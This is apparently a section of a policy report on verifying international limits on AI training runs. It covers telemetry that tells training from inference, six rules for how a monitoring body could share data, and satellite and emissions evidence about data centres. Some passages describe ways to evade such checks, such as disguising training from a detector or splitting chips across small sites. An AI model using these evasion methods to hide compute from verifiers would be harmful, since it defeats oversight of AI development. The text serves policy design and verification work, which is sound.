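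Even a trace of electricity use can reveal whether chips are training a model or running a finished one, which is called inference. Training takes about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), because it adds a second stage of calculation that takes twice as much computing as the first. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* cites a study that found that chips in training reach their peak power together, which leaves an operator only about 3 percent of spare power capacity, compared with about 21 percent in inference. A trace with a value for every second would show these short peaks, which hourly averages would smooth out.

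Cloud companies already keep usage records to bill their customers, as *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out. If a monitoring body asked for an hourly trace, the record would therefore often exist.

Figures that are harmless separately can reveal more together. If the body published both a run's total operations and the number of chips, a competitor could divide the total by the chips' combined peak speed and conclude that the run took at least 15 days. With a good guess about efficiency, the competitor's estimate would be close to 30 days. The body could avoid this by publishing only that the run exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

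Totals are also less useful for checking compliance. Suppose the agreement limited each training run to 10²⁶ operations. A site's monthly total of 2.6 × 10²⁶ could come from one forbidden run or from several permitted ones, and only more detailed records would show which.

### Six access rules

Practice under the test ban and the EU's handling of data centre figures suggest six rules that an AI body could adopt. No international body has tried them for AI, so any claim about how well they would work there is an inference. In this example, the body holds four records of the 30-day run: the site's location, its number of chips, the hourly trace and the total. The developer keeps the model's weights.

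**Members only.** The body could copy the CTBTO's basic rule and give every member government all four records. But a government could pass the hourly trace to its own AI companies, and this would be hard to detect. Each new member could also leak the data, so developers would probably resist this rule more as the membership grew. States without specialists would gain little from this access, as many of the test ban's signatories have found.

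**The body could share data with named recipients for one purpose**, on the model of the tsunami agreements. An electricity grid operator needs to know when a 100-megawatt load will switch on or off, so the body could send it the power figures for that purpose alone. It could also send reports of software flaws to the national teams that help companies fix them. The body would have trouble enforcing the limit on use, however. In some countries the agency that defends computer networks belongs to an intelligence service that also breaks into them, and such an agency might exploit a flaw before helping anyone fix it.

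**Contracted researchers.** Scientists could apply for the hourly trace under a contract, as they do for the test ban's data through vDEC. Instead of sending them files, the body could run programs they submit on the records and release only the results. Because the body would otherwise choose who may criticise it, an independent panel could decide on applications, and the body could publish how many were refused and why. The rules should also state that repeating somebody else's analysis is a valid reason to apply, which vDEC's rules leave unclear.

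**Delayed or aggregated publication.** The body could release the hourly trace after two years, when the developer would probably have replaced the model. The trace would then come too late to help settle a dispute. Members might also postpone the release repeatedly, much as the CTBTO's members published two years of old seismic measurements and then stopped. To prevent this, publication could be automatic unless members voted against it.

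Aggregation means publishing totals for a group of sites, as the EU does. How much this hides depends on the size of the group. If a country has only one large data centre, the national total is that site's total. In a country with 50 such sites running all year, the example run would make up less than 0.2 percent of the total, and no outsider could tell it had happened.

**Methods but not data.** The body could publish its software, thresholds and error rates. Scientists could then look for mistakes by testing the software on their own chips, but they couldn't check whether the body had applied it properly to a particular case. Cheats could study the software too. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* describes a contest between a program that detects training and an opponent that tries to disguise it. The paper speculates that the opponent may learn to hide many of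 the signs but will find energy use harder to hide, because training can't do without the extra calculations. If that is right, the body could safely publish a method that relies on energy use, but might have to keep others secret.

**Pre-agreed emergency release.** After Fukushima, the CTBTO's members could not agree in time to let the secretariat publish its readings, and Austria published them on its own. An AI body could avoid a similar delay if its members decided in advance which events count as emergencies, which records it would release and who would approve the release. If a thief stole a model that could break into hospital systems, the body might immediately name the kinds of systems at risk but withhold the technical details until the owners had fixed their systems.

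But somebody has to decide whether an unclear event qualifies. If the decision requires consensus, the state responsible for the accident can block it. A head of the secretariat who decides alone may make a powerful enemy, as José Bustani did at the chemical weapons body. Members could let the head decide and allow a majority to reverse the decision within a few days, but a reversal could not undo a warning that newspapers had already printed.

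The table shows what each rule would reveal about the example run, assuming that member states have full access in every case and that the other rules add to it. A state outside the agreement would see about as much as the journalist.

| Rule | A member state | A scientist | A journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members only | Location, number of chips, hourly trace and total | Nothing, unless her government nominates her | Nothing |
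| Named recipients | The same, with a direct feed to its grid operator | Nothing, unless she works for a recipient | Only what the recipient announces |
| Contracted researchers | The same | The hourly trace, under contract | The scientist's results, without the trace |
| Delayed or aggregated publication | The same | The national total each year and the hourly trace after two years | The same as the scientist |
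| Methods but not data | The same | Software and error rates, but nothing on this run | The same as the scientist |
| Emergency release | The same | Nothing, unless an emergency occurs | The same as the scientist |

### Public sources as a substitute for open seismology

Outside scientists could test claims about North Korea because open seismic stations had recorded the same waves as the official network. Data centres also have features that outsiders can observe, such as cooling equipment and gas turbine exhaust.

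Epoch AI looks for three features in satellite images that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. It estimates the cooling capacity from the type of equipment and the number and size of the fans. It uses that estimate to calculate how much power the computers can use, and then how many chips that power could run. It checks the results against building permits, pollution permits and company statements.

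Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For the example site, this gives roughly 71,000 to 140,000 chips, or 1.9 to 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations a month, if the analysts have guessed the type of chip correctly. The analysts could show that the site was big enough for the run, but not that the run took place.

Outside researchers can estimate a site's computing power without the host government's consent. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has computing power equal to 81,000 H100 chips and uses 170 megawatts. Assuming 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100 equivalent, the site could perform about 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 30 days. Anyone can read the estimate, and Chinese officials who think it is wrong could publish a better one.

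Satellite and aerial images have already contradicted official accounts. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an analyst examined a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations. The analyst allowed that the company might have meant something else by "steel structures". In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at an xAI data centre, though the company had permits for only 15. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines.

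The analyst proposes satellite images as one way to check future AI agreements, but found the images better for following construction than for tracking what a finished site does. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It studies the gas turbines that power Colossus 2, another data centre of the same company (now called SpaceXAI), using a NASA instrument that measures air pollution over the United States every hour.

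A single image was too noisy to show the plume reliably, so the team rotated the images to align the wind direction and averaged them over two weeks. They then compared the method with pollution meters at seven power stations, found that the meter readings were 1.78 times as high as its estimates, and corrected for this. After February 2026 the turbines released about 870 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, roughly 19 times the amount expected from the permit for the permanent plant. Most of the turbines in use were temporary and lacked the required filters.

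Emissions rose more slowly than the number of installed turbines, so the company was probably running only some of them at first. That is evidence of activity, which a photograph of the building can't provide. But the satellite could not have detected the plant if its emissions had been at the permitted level. This method would miss a data centre with clean turbines or an ordinary grid connection, much as distant seismometers miss a well-muffled test.

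Grid data could fill part of this gap, but only if the electricity company cooperates, which it may not do in a hostile state. *How to Catch a GPU* adds that small sites have no distinctive pattern of electricity use. In grid data, a data centre that draws less than 10 megawatts can look like a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse. A government that wanted to hide the example run might spread the chips over a hundred one-megawatt sites, though the connections between them would slow the work down.

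Coverage is also incomplete. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database contained 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, where permits are easier to find. The analysts often don't know which company uses a site. The public record also has no equivalent of radionuclide data, which can confirm that an explosion was nuclear, because no outside measurement shows whether the chips trained a forbidden model.

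A monitoring body could strengthen these sources by paying for them. Satellite images cost from about 15 dollars to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so regular pictures of a few hundred sites would cost much less than a worldwide network of stations. The images would contain no member's confidential records, so the body could publish them if its contracts with the satellite companies allowed it. *From Particles to Policy* makes a similar case for solar geoengineering, favouring a common, open measurement system that is easy to use and hard to evade.

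The body could also commit to responding to outside findings. For example, it might have to ask a state to explain whenever a published estimate was more than twice the declared figure. If a government declared 40,000 chips at the example site and outsiders estimated 100,000, the government would have to explain the difference. This threshold is inferred from Epoch AI's error figures, and a body would want to test it on sites whose size it already knew.
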